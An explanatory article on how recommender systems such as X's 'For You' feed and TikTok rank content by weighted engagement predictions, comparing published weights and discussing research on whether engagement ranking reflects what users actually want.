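# Objectives and values in recommender systems

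## How a feed is ranked and what the dispute over its harms is about

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Such systems pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs in a playlist, the products on a shop's front page and many of the advertisements people see. Unlike a search engine, a recommender doesn't need the user to type a query, so the company that runs it can choose almost freely what to show.

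The technique is older than social media's use of it. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, dates the first widely known large-scale recommender to Amazon in the late 1990s, followed by Netflix's in 2000. Facebook and Twitter started with a simpler feed of posts from the accounts a user followed. Both later added a reshare button, which let posts spread well beyond their authors' followers. Social media companies made recommendation algorithms central only in the 2010s, and Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016. TikTok, which launched that year, built its product around predicted response and relied little on whom users followed.

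The volume of posts explains much of the shift to ranked feeds. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it ranked its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. When people see only part of a feed, whoever sets the order also decides what they see. This is equally true of a reverse-chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first).

A recommender system ranks a feed by its objective, the quantity that engineers build the system to maximize. Most large platforms use some form of predicted user activity. The dispute over how feeds harm people is largely about whether this choice of objective causes the harm or whether the rest of the system would cause it anyway.

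### One request, from start to finish

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough about its "For You" feed to trace a single request through it. The current code first came out on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, and X (2026) issued a fuller version in May. However, X had also published code in 2023 and never updated it, as Social Media Today pointed out. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questioned whether releasing part of the code would clarify much, since the exact role of the AI model Grok remained unclear. The May release includes only a miniature trained model, so an outsider can run the procedure but cannot reproduce the live feed.

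When a user opens X, its servers fetch her recent history (what she liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts she follows. They then collect candidate posts from two places. Posts from accounts she follows come from a fast store of recent posts. To find posts from the rest of the platform, the system uses one neural network to convert her history into a list of numbers and another to convert each post into a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. This step is deliberately crude because the pool is so large. Candidate generation has to cut possibly billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), a survey by academics and staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and other organisations.

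Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, old posts, her own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, posts with words she has muted, and subscriber-only posts she cannot open.

The ranking model then uses her history to estimate, for each remaining post, the probability that she will take each of fifteen actions. Eleven are actions a platform would generally like to see: liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, quoting it, sharing it, clicking on it, opening the author's profile, playing the video, enlarging the photo, lingering, and following the author. The other four are signs of displeasure: tapping "not interested", blocking, muting, and reporting. X built the model so that a post gets the same predictions whatever else is in the batch.

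The system combines the fifteen probabilities into one score with a weighted sum, giving negative weights to actions such as blocking and reporting. It then applies rules for the feed as a whole, lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusting those of posts from accounts she does not follow. It sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore and trims duplicate branches of the same conversation, and a separate module inserts ads. The app displays the result and records what she does with it, adding to the history that the next request fetches.

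Stray and colleagues say large commercial recommenders commonly follow much the same sequence: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. They warn that this description is greatly simplified.

Ranking systems predict individual engagement less well than their complexity suggests. Narayanan puts the chance that someone engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He argues that the systems are powerful in aggregate, because they are good at finding posts that will appeal to very many people and at matching niche posts to the few who want them.

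### Engagement, and what counts as a signal

The industry calls the actions on X's list engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. It is therefore a measurable proxy for something wanted that nobody measures directly. Narayanan defines it as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. He explains that a company may want revenue, contented users, perhaps even a healthier public life, but a computer can't use these goals to decide which of several hundred posts to show a particular person right now. Engagement is appealing because it gives the system feedback on every post.

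Engineers also sort signals by whether the user meant to give them. A system infers implicit signals from behaviour, such as how long someone watched. Users give explicit signals on purpose, for example by answering a survey or tapping "not interested". Some signals are hard to classify. When a user likes a friend's wedding photo, the like is meant for the friend, but the ranking system also uses it as evidence of the user's taste in posts.

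Implicit signals dominate because there are many more of them. YouTube researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views, and left out thumbs and surveys, for this reason. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos. Surveys reach a very small fraction of users. Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube has asked them to evaluate earlier recommendations. Some companies then train a model on the answers to predict how other users would have answered.

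### Five things people call "the algorithm"

In the Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'* (2026), Emily Weinstein, who studies young people and technology at Harvard, reports that "the algorithm" has gone from a minor to a central part of how teenagers talk about their lives online. Adults also give it a central place in policy debates. The word can refer to at least five things, and a company can change any one of them without changing the others.

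The prediction model estimates how likely a person is to take a given action, based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The objective defines which actions are worth having, which a more accurate model cannot determine. In 2012 YouTube changed its objective from the chance of a click to expected viewing time, because the pursuit of clicks had filled the site with lurid thumbnails. It still predicted what users would do from past behaviour.

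Engagement objectives themselves differ widely. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, compares feeds by how much they prioritise active responses over passive watching, narrow interests over broad appeal, unfamiliar material over known tastes, and recent posts over old ones. She observes that people tend to end intense experiences sooner, pleasant or not, so platforms that maximise viewing time also tend to recommend low-intensity content, contrary to the common view that optimising for engagement promotes outrage. Findings about a feed that rewards comments may therefore not apply to one that rewards watching.

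The company metric is the number managers use to judge whether a product change succeeded. They usually get it from an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a changed version and compares them with the rest. The metric can differ from the system's objective, as when a system ranks posts by predicted replies while the company tracks how many people open the app each day. Stray and colleagues describe how firms handle conflicts between the two. For example, if a team adds a measure of diversity to a news ranking and the test shows more diversity but less engagement, staff negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. They may drop the new objective at this stage even if everyone likes it in principle.

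The interface is how items appear and what a user can do with them. It includes autoplay, swiping, visible like counts, notifications and the reshare button. Narayanan notes that social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, and that their behavioural expertise is useful for the interface. Very little human insight into what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking itself.

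Business models also influence ranking. An advertising company sells attention, a subscription service has to keep people from cancelling, and a shop wants sales. A public broadcaster may want none of these; the Swedish one asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. Edelson holds that business models drive the design of feeds, but the link is probably looser than that. Stray and colleagues point out that in many settings better content ranking does not translate directly into revenue, and that even advertising-funded services often choose content and advertisements with separate systems that have different objectives.

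### The alleged harms and the rival explanations

Critics allege that recommender systems keep people scrolling when they would rather stop, harm their mental health (especially that of teenagers), make political and social groups more hostile to one another, and let false or shallow material crowd out better information.

Jonathan Stray, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors attribute much of the problem to the objective a feed is ranked by. They argue that ranking by predicted reactions may or may not produce value for anybody, and that most metrics are proxies, so using one to make decisions can widen the gap between it and what people care about. They propose measuring other things and ranking by those. Narayanan writes more bluntly that people who want to go back to chronological feeds confuse recommendation in general with the one kind they have met, which optimises for engagement.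 Stray and his co-authors concede that most studies of well-being cannot separate the effect of ranking from the rest of social media, and that researchers have found television, which is not personalised, to be addictive in a similar sense. Their diagnosis would also let the companies that employ several of them keep their recommender systems.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, doubt that changing the ranking would be enough. They suspect that the problem lies in the architecture of the platforms, where people reshare what provokes them, reshares determine who becomes visible and gains followers, and the resulting network shapes what everyone sees next. Their evidence is a simulated platform that they describe as free of recommendation algorithms, although half of every simulated timeline consisted of widely reposted material from strangers. Other critics worry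 less about networks than about personalised selection itself. Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science, gives an account in the Harvard Gazette that does not depend on what the ranking maximises: the device selects what the user sees, the user reacts, and the reaction feeds the next selection.

This draws on an older argument by Winner (1986), whose *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* criticized the habit of treating technologies as neutral tools that people merely use well or badly. In one of his cases, nobody intended the harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes cheaply, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only concentrated, large-scale growing. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner separates the yes-or-no choice of adopting a technology from later choices about its features.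 For feeds, the yes-or-no choice is whether to rank by predicted response at all, and the choice of objective is one of the later choices.

It is less clear which side this helps. Winner distinguishes devices whose particular design settles a social question from "inherently political" technologies, which seem to require, or at least closely fit, certain relations of power. Someone who claims that feeds do harm under any objective has to argue that they are something like the second kind, and Winner himself calls arguments about such cases much more troublesome. His point about particular designs fits Stray's position just as well.

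The platforms give a different answer, that a feed mostly reflects what its user chooses. X's documentation describes its feed in roughly these terms. The model learns what is relevant to a person from what she liked, replied to and shared, and the score lowers the rank of what she would probably dislike. Narayanan, drawing on internal documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked, reconstructs the engineers' principle as "the algorithm knows best". In his invented example, someone proposes ranking work-related posts higher during office hours. The engineer replies that people may secretly want to goof off at work, and that if they do want the change, the algorithm will discover it.

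This raises a serious question about who gets to overrule a person's taste. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has written a book on algorithmic harm, tells the Harvard Gazette that he likes recommendation algorithms and is content to see nothing about hockey or Bach. He objects when they exploit a lack of information or a bias such as short-sightedness. Opponents focus on the same problem, since people can click on things they would not choose on reflection. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports, for instance, that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected.

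All of these explanations can be partly true, and the remaining question is how much each one contributes. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to choose between "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity", because the behaviour and the ranking reinforce each other.

### What would tell them apart

The cleanest test changes only the ranking objective and keeps the people, the pool of posts and the interface the same. If hostility or distress falls, the original objective was responsible for at least that much of it. If neither changes, the case against the objective is weaker, but only for the alternative the researchers tried and the weeks they tested it.

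A companion test removes the predicted score and shows posts in reverse-chronological order. If harm remains, the likely causes are the network, the interface or people's own tastes. To isolate tastes, researchers must also compare what people click on with what they say they want, or with what they choose when given control of the feed.

Removing a feed's ranking is an imperfect test of whether the ranking causes harm. Chronological order is itself a rule that favours people who post often, and Narayanan observes that it has its own rich-get-richer effects. People may also spend less time on a chronological feed, so harm could fall simply because they use it less. And if a harm persists without the ranking, the ranking may still make it worse.

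Researchers also have difficulty getting access to feeds. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes two main ways to test changed feeds on real users. Researchers can write a browser add-on that moves posts up or down on a volunteer's own screen, which takes technical skill, money and people willing to install it. They can also work with a platform, but platforms increasingly restrict this.

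Neither route avoids a problem Narayanan raises with experiments on individuals, which assume that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. If a ranking makes politicians ruder, the control group sees the ruder politicians too, so the experiment may show no difference between the groups.

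## How predicted actions and weights become a ranking score

In the feeds whose formulas have become public, the objective comes down to a short piece of arithmetic. For every post that survives filtering, a model predicts how one user would react to it, and the system combines the predictions into a single number:

score = Σ over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

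Σ means that the system multiplies the probability by the weight for each action on its list and adds up the results. Each probability is a number between 0 and 1 for a particular user and post, so the same post gets different scores for different people. The company's staff choose the weights. If they set each weight to what they think the action is worth, the score is the expected value of showing the post, much as a lottery ticket's expected value is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of posts, so doubling every weight would leave the feed unchanged.

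The sum covers only what this user is likely to do with this post. A reply that insults the author adds as much to the score as one that thanks her, unless engineers build a separate prediction for insults.

### A worked example

Suppose the model predicts how one user will respond to two posts. For Post A, it estimates a probability of 0.10 for a like, 0.01 for a reply and 0.0005 for negative feedback (such as tapping "not interested"). For Post B, perhaps a provocative claim about politics, it estimates a lower probability of a like (0.04) but higher probabilities of a reply (0.03) and negative feedback (0.004).

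| Rule | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.110 | 0.070 | A |
| Like 0.5, reply 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.425 | B |
| The same, with negative feedback at −74 | 0.148 | 0.129 | A |
| The same, with A's score multiplied by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow its author | 0.111 | 0.129 | B |

The predictions are the same in every row, but the winner changes three times. Without the negative term, B overtakes A when a reply weighs more than three times as much as a like. The penalty then has to be larger than about 68.6 to put A back in front, so reducing it from 74 to 65 would put B ahead again.

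As the example shows, a company's values affect the ranking through four choices: which actions the model predicts, how much each one counts, how heavily signs of displeasure count against a post, and which rules apply after the weighted predictions are added up.

### Twitter's weights of 2023

The weights in the example (0.5, 13.5 and −74) are historical. Twitter published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. According to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (Knight First Amendment Institute), this was the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter adjusted the weights too often to keep them in the code, so it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

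Twitter also replaced the list of weights soon after publishing it. Its engineers said the first numbers were left over from the years under Jack Dorsey, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gave an early reading in which one reply counted as much as 27 retweets. In the replacement list, a retweet had a weight of 1 and a reply 13.5. The largest positive weight, 75, was for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. Clicking through to a profile had a weight of 12, and playing at least half of a video had a weight of 0.005.

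The list has ten entries, and an action missing from such a list cannot raise a post's score. Narayanan was pleased to find no prediction of whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling, because ranking by pauses favours trashy posts that people can't help staring at. His reading may be too generous, since *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* includes lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among the ten kinds of engagement that Twitter predicted in April 2023.

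Twitter did not release its trained models or their training data, because doing so would have violated users' privacy. For most categories of rule-breaking, it also withheld the code for training the models that detect violations, although platforms increasingly use such models to demote borderline posts without telling anyone. Narayanan considers the data much more important than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

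### What X published in 2026 and what it kept back

The code X released in January 2026 computes the same kind of sum, but a new model supplies the predictions. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that in 2023 engineers still defined hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained images and how many followers its author had. X says it has now removed all of these features and most of its other hand-written rules. It replaced them with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from Grok, the language model of its parent company, xAI.

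X did not include the weights in its release. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that developers had looked for them and confirmed they were hidden, while rumours circulated of a "75x" boost for replies, probably based on the 2023 list. Outsiders could see that X added up weighted predictions but not how much each one counted. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works now.

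The numbers came out on 13 August 2026, together with the code that X uses to train and run its ranking model. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (the title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main ones. They can be set beside those of 2023:

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
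| Negative feedback short of a report | −74 | not interested −43.2, block −31.2, mute −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Copying a post's link has the largest weight of the familiar positive actions, 20. Quoting a post and sending it by direct message get 5 each, following the author 4, opening a post 0.4 and following a link out of X 0.2. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough whose writer used AI to trace the August code, counts about sixty predictions, up from fifteen in the code X published earlier in the year. They include the number of seconds the user will spend on the post, weighted at 0.004 per second. The model also predicts whether she will linger at all, but X gives that prediction a weight of zero.

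X still withholds the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop spammers from using them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X let outside specialists in recommender systems review the code before the release. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that people outside the company could run some of the systems, including the ranker, though in reduced versions and on synthetic data. Several Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside X can check that its servers use the published code, and that the code may not include the controls staff can use on the live system.

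The weights can be used to check claims by X's managers. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that, after a study of rage bait on the platform, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies but said that "this is no longer true". The August list only partly supports this. The reply's weight has fallen from 27 times the like's to ten times, but X adds 15 to it when the post is original and its author and the user follow each other. For those posts the reply's weight is 20, higher than in 2023.

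### Why a weight is not a price

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post. The number of likes or reports the post has already received does not enter the sum. X's engineers added this explanation to the code the day after the August weights appeared, because many people had divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Landian News had made the same mistake about the 2023 weights, describing them as points a tweet earns when it receives a reply.

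The engineers also explained why the penalty is so large. The predicted probability of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report with a small weight would never influence anything. On these figures, the report term for an average post subtracts less than half of what the like term adds (234 / 1,000 = 0.234, against 0.5). A weight therefore expresses how much the company cares about an action and also compensates for how rare the action is.

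This limits what anyone can learn from a published list of weights. Copying a link may weigh 40 times as much as a like because X's staff think it shows real enthusiasm, because few people do it, or for both reasons. A post's rank depends on how its weighted predictions differ from those of other posts, so an action with the same predicted probability for every post has no effect on the order, whatever its weight. To know how much replies affect ranking on X, an outsider would need the spread of its live predictions as well as the weights.

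According to Antipov, X's engineers gave the same reason why a crowd cannot suppress a post just by reporting it: reports mainly affect recommendations to people who behave similarly, and they count in the ranking only when the post appeared in the reporting person's home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, noting that the formula subtracts no points for each report but that coordinated reports could still influence moderation or the data on which X trains its models.

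Negative terms can still change the ranking. Under the August weights, with "not interested" as the negative feedback, Post A from the example scores 0.078. Post B scores −0.003, because the 0.4% chance of that feedback slightly outweighs all its other terms combined. Without the negative terms, B would have outranked A, 0.17 to 0.10. X compresses negative sums into a narrow band just above zero, which preserves their order but places them below every post with a positive sum. The penalties also give users some influence over what they see. Narayanan recommended spending a little time telling Twitter what one didn't want, although he thought clearer controls would be far better.

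### Rules applied after the sum

In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. Narayanan warned against assuming that this multiplied their reach by the same amount. A higher score changes who sees a tweet, and those users' reactions change later predictions, so the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. Only Twitter could have measured the gain, by running an A/B test.

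X's August code contains a longer series of such rules. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Another rule reduces scores to 75% for everything except original posts by accounts the user follows. X can also lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if it has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. A further step reorders the feed so that neighbouring posts are less similar, which somewhat lowers the total score.

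These rules reflect judgments about fairness to new authors, variety, and how much of a feed should come from strangers, and none of them depends on a prediction about the post. Some serve people other than the user. X's software may move ordinary posts after ranking so that advertisements appear only beside material that advertisers consider safe. Another rule removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian law on the 2026 elections. X also applies stricter safety filters to posts by strangers, with 26 checks that it skips when the user follows the author, so a post can reach its author's followers and nobody else. The author would then see normal reactions from regular readers and none from new readers, a pattern that the weights alone would not explain.

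### TikTok's formula

In December 2021 the New York Times reported a similar formula for TikTok. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, had obtained an internal document written for employees, and Gizmodo reproduced the equation:

Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

The newspaper didn't define the terms, but *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets P as a predicted probability, E as an estimate of how long the user will watch, and V as the value TikTok places on each response. On that reading, the equation is the same weighted sum, except that viewing time enters as a duration rather than as a yes-or-no event. A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that the document was authentic and said it was meant to explain the system to less technical staff. The document calls the equation "highly simplified" and says the real one follows the same logic.

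None of the V values became public, so the formula shows which kinds of behaviour TikTok counted but not whether a minute of viewing outweighed a comment. The simplified version also has no negative term. The document gave the algorithm four goals (user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value), but none of them appears in the equation. According to the Times, TikTok optimised for whether users return and how long they stay, to gain more daily users. Someone at TikTok had to decide that likes, comments and playing time would stand in for these goals, as Facebook's staff did when they chose the weights for "meaningful social interactions".

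### When the objective moves into a reward model

Since 2024 several companies have rebuilt their recommenders along the lines of large language models, and engineers often call the new systems generative. Some of these systems keep the same objective as before. Meta's HSTU, described in 2024, treats a person's history as a sequence of items and actions, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. When it ranks candidates, it still predicts several kinds of engagement, and someone still has to decide how to weigh them. People also have to choose the weights for X's transformer, which replaced hand-written features but left the weights in a configuration file that X could publish.

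OneRec, which the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou introduced in 2025, replaces both candidate generation and ranking with a single model. Each video has a short code, and the model generates the codes of the videos to show next. Kuaishou's engineers first trained it on past viewing sessions they judged good by criteria such as how many videos the user watched, for how long, and whether she liked or shared any. Selecting these sessions already sets an objective, because the model learns to produce more sessions like them.

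A second network, called a reward model, then scores what the generator proposes, and training makes high-scoring proposals more likely. In the version Kuaishou described in June 2025, the reward model learns to combine the usual predictions, such as likes and long views, into one score personalized to each user. Kuaishou's engineers wanted to avoid tuning weights by hand, which they found difficult and which gave everyone the same trade-offs. OneRec-V2, from August 2025, also takes rewards directly from users' behaviour. It treats a video as a success if the user watched it for unusually long compared with other videos of similar length, and as a failure if they said they disliked it.

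A learned reward is harder for outsiders to inspect than a list of weights. When a network merges the predictions, there is no fixed weight to publish, such as Twitter's 13.5 for a reply. The trade-off is spread over the network's parameters and can differ between users. Publishing the network would raise the privacy problem that kept Twitter from releasing its models in 2023, whereas a list of weights exposes nobody's behaviour. Narayanan argued for this reason that platforms should disclose how they define engagement even if they release no code. A learned trade-off also takes more work to change, because engineers have to retrain the network instead of editing a weight in a file.

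But the technology explains only part of the secrecy. X had an ordinary list of weights in January 2026 and chose not to publish it until August. Some rewards are also easy to state, such as OneRec-V2's rule about viewing time, which takes one sentence. People with access to a reward model can test it by, for instance, giving it pairs of videos that differ mainly in how likely the user is to comment and recording which one scores higher. A company's staff could do this today, and so could inspectors or researchers if the company gave them access.

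Anyone else has to study what the feed selects, a method that works the same way for a weighted sum and a generative model. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023, a month before Twitter published any weights. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and compared them with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

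## What clicks and viewing time reveal about what people want

Engagement-based ranking assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. On this view, a user who watches a third cooking video when she could have closed the app must have preferred the video to anything else she could have done with that time. The assumption is attractive because watching takes time, so it seems to be stronger evidence of preference than telling a survey that one loves documentaries, which takes almost no effort. It also lets a company avoid deciding what is good for people.

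Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that a recommender predicts clicks, while the people who run it hope to identify preferences. They find the same gap in software that imitates radiologists. The software predicts the diagnosis a doctor makes in the moment, although its designers want her considered judgement.

Impulse is the most familiar source of the gap between what people click on and what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she actually hopes he will move it. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right, but the host would see the same behaviour.

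Clicks driven by curiosity are also misleading, because people click before they see the content. Someone who opens a post with a teasing headline wanted to find out what it said, but she may regret opening it. YouTube partly addressed this problem in 2012 by switching from clicks to viewing time, but people also sit through dull videos to reach a promised ending.

A choice also gives no evidence about options the person never saw, and in a feed the recommender picks the options and their order. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, listed by number of previous downloads. Songs that got early downloads moved up the list and attracted more. A song's quality, which the experimenters measured separately, poorly predicted how popular it became.

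Finally, people sometimes make deliberate choices that they later regret. A man who decides at midnight to watch two more episodes may know what he is doing and still wish the next morning that the app had made it harder to keep watching.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the chip bowl example. They assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

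The user scrolls through items one at a time. She has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item in front of it, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and cares about the whole visit. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves straight on to the next one. Only when it doesn't can the reflective self decide whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that it may lose control once inside. Four quantities describe the situation:

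- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self. They call this moreishness, after the British word for food that makes people want another bite.

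A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v̄ − W after subtracting what she gave up. In the second phase she has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep scrolling. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs her W and gives her nothing. So, as long as she visits at all:

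items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform observes only the first line. Both of its terms are positive, so more span or more temptation lengthens the visit. Temptation has a minus sign in the second line.

Take W = 1, and suppose a platform starts with content that isn't tempting at all. It then tries three changes, each of which raises the average visit from two items to five:

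| Feed | p | q | v̄ | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

In an A/B test that measured only visit length, all three changes would look equally successful. In the second row, the user wanted two items, got three more that she didn't want, and lost three quarters of the value of her visit. In the third row, she is far better off. The last row shows that longer visits need not make users better off even when temptation plays no part, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

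If the platform keeps raising p in the second row, visits grow to six items at p = 0.8, where their value to the user is zero. Past that point, the user's reflective self expects a visit to have negative value, so the user stops opening the app. Managers would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, with no warning in the data on visit length. Kleinberg and his co-authors connect this with people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

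Temptation can benefit the user in the model, because tempting content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ = 3 + p, with q still at 0.5. As p increases to 0.29, the user's valuation rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.2. It then falls, while visits keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.85. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's valuation up to p = 0.29, but a bad one from there to about 0.85. It works well throughout if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, but a platform can't confirm either condition from viewing time alone.

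A platform could also ask people how they felt after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, temptation is outlasting interest (p is larger than q). The platform could count how many people come back as well as how long they stay, since longer visits by fewer people suggest that the content is junk food. Or it could insert a suggested break and see who leaves. A break gives the reflective self a chance to act and shouldn't much affect someone who is still interested.

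The model contains no data, so it shows that long sessions can be bad for people but not how often they are. It assumes that users correctly forecast their own losses and that their tastes don't change. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences, which is a moral judgement as well as a modelling choice.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

For the audit in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and her co-authors surveyed American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 participants completed 1,730 surveys, up to four each. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the ranked tweets, so that nobody read them early. Participants then saw tweets from the ranked and chronological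 feeds in random order. An average of 2.35 of the ten tweets from each feed appeared in both.

For each tweet, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They expressed differences in standard deviations (SD), using the spread of participants' averages in the chronological feed as the unit. The raw averages help to show how large the differences were:

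| Outcome | Chronological | Ranked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in tweets (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 SD |
| Tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 SD |
| Effect on view of the reader's out-group (−2 to +2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 SD |
| Wants tweets like this, all tweets (−1 to +1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 SD |
| Wants tweets like this, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 SD |

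Among political tweets, the rise in authors' anger was even larger, at 0.75 SD. Readers of the ranked feed felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness. The researchers had expected the increase in happiness but had predicted less of the negative emotions. Readers also felt slightly better about their own political side.

Twitter's internal A/B tests found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so judging by their behaviour, they preferred it. When asked, however, users only slightly preferred the ranked feed for tweets in general, and they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets. Treating behaviour as revealed preference rules out such a gap between what people do and what they say they want.

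The ranked feed contained about one more hostile tweet in every 32 than the chronological feed. Participants rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed, but the average rating was still well above zero, so on the whole they wanted to see them. The audit supports the claim that engagement ranking gave users somewhat worse political tweets than recency did, by their own ratings, but not the stronger claim that it showed them political tweets they hated.

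Some features of the design make the result hard to generalize. The ranked feed could include strangers' tweets and the chronological feed could not, so the feeds differed in which tweets they could show as well as in their order. The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users generally. Answering questions about some twenty tweets is tiring, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and got similar results when the language model GPT-4 labeled the tweets' content. Reactions during a reading session are also weak evidence of lasting attitudes.

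The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. They scored each participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking.

It also tilted towards content the reader agreed with. Almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, which suggests that people object to insults mainly when they are the target. How readers felt about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

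A pool of twenty tweets, about half of them picked for engagement, may have contained few civil posts by opponents, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile material without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

### Quick choices as training data

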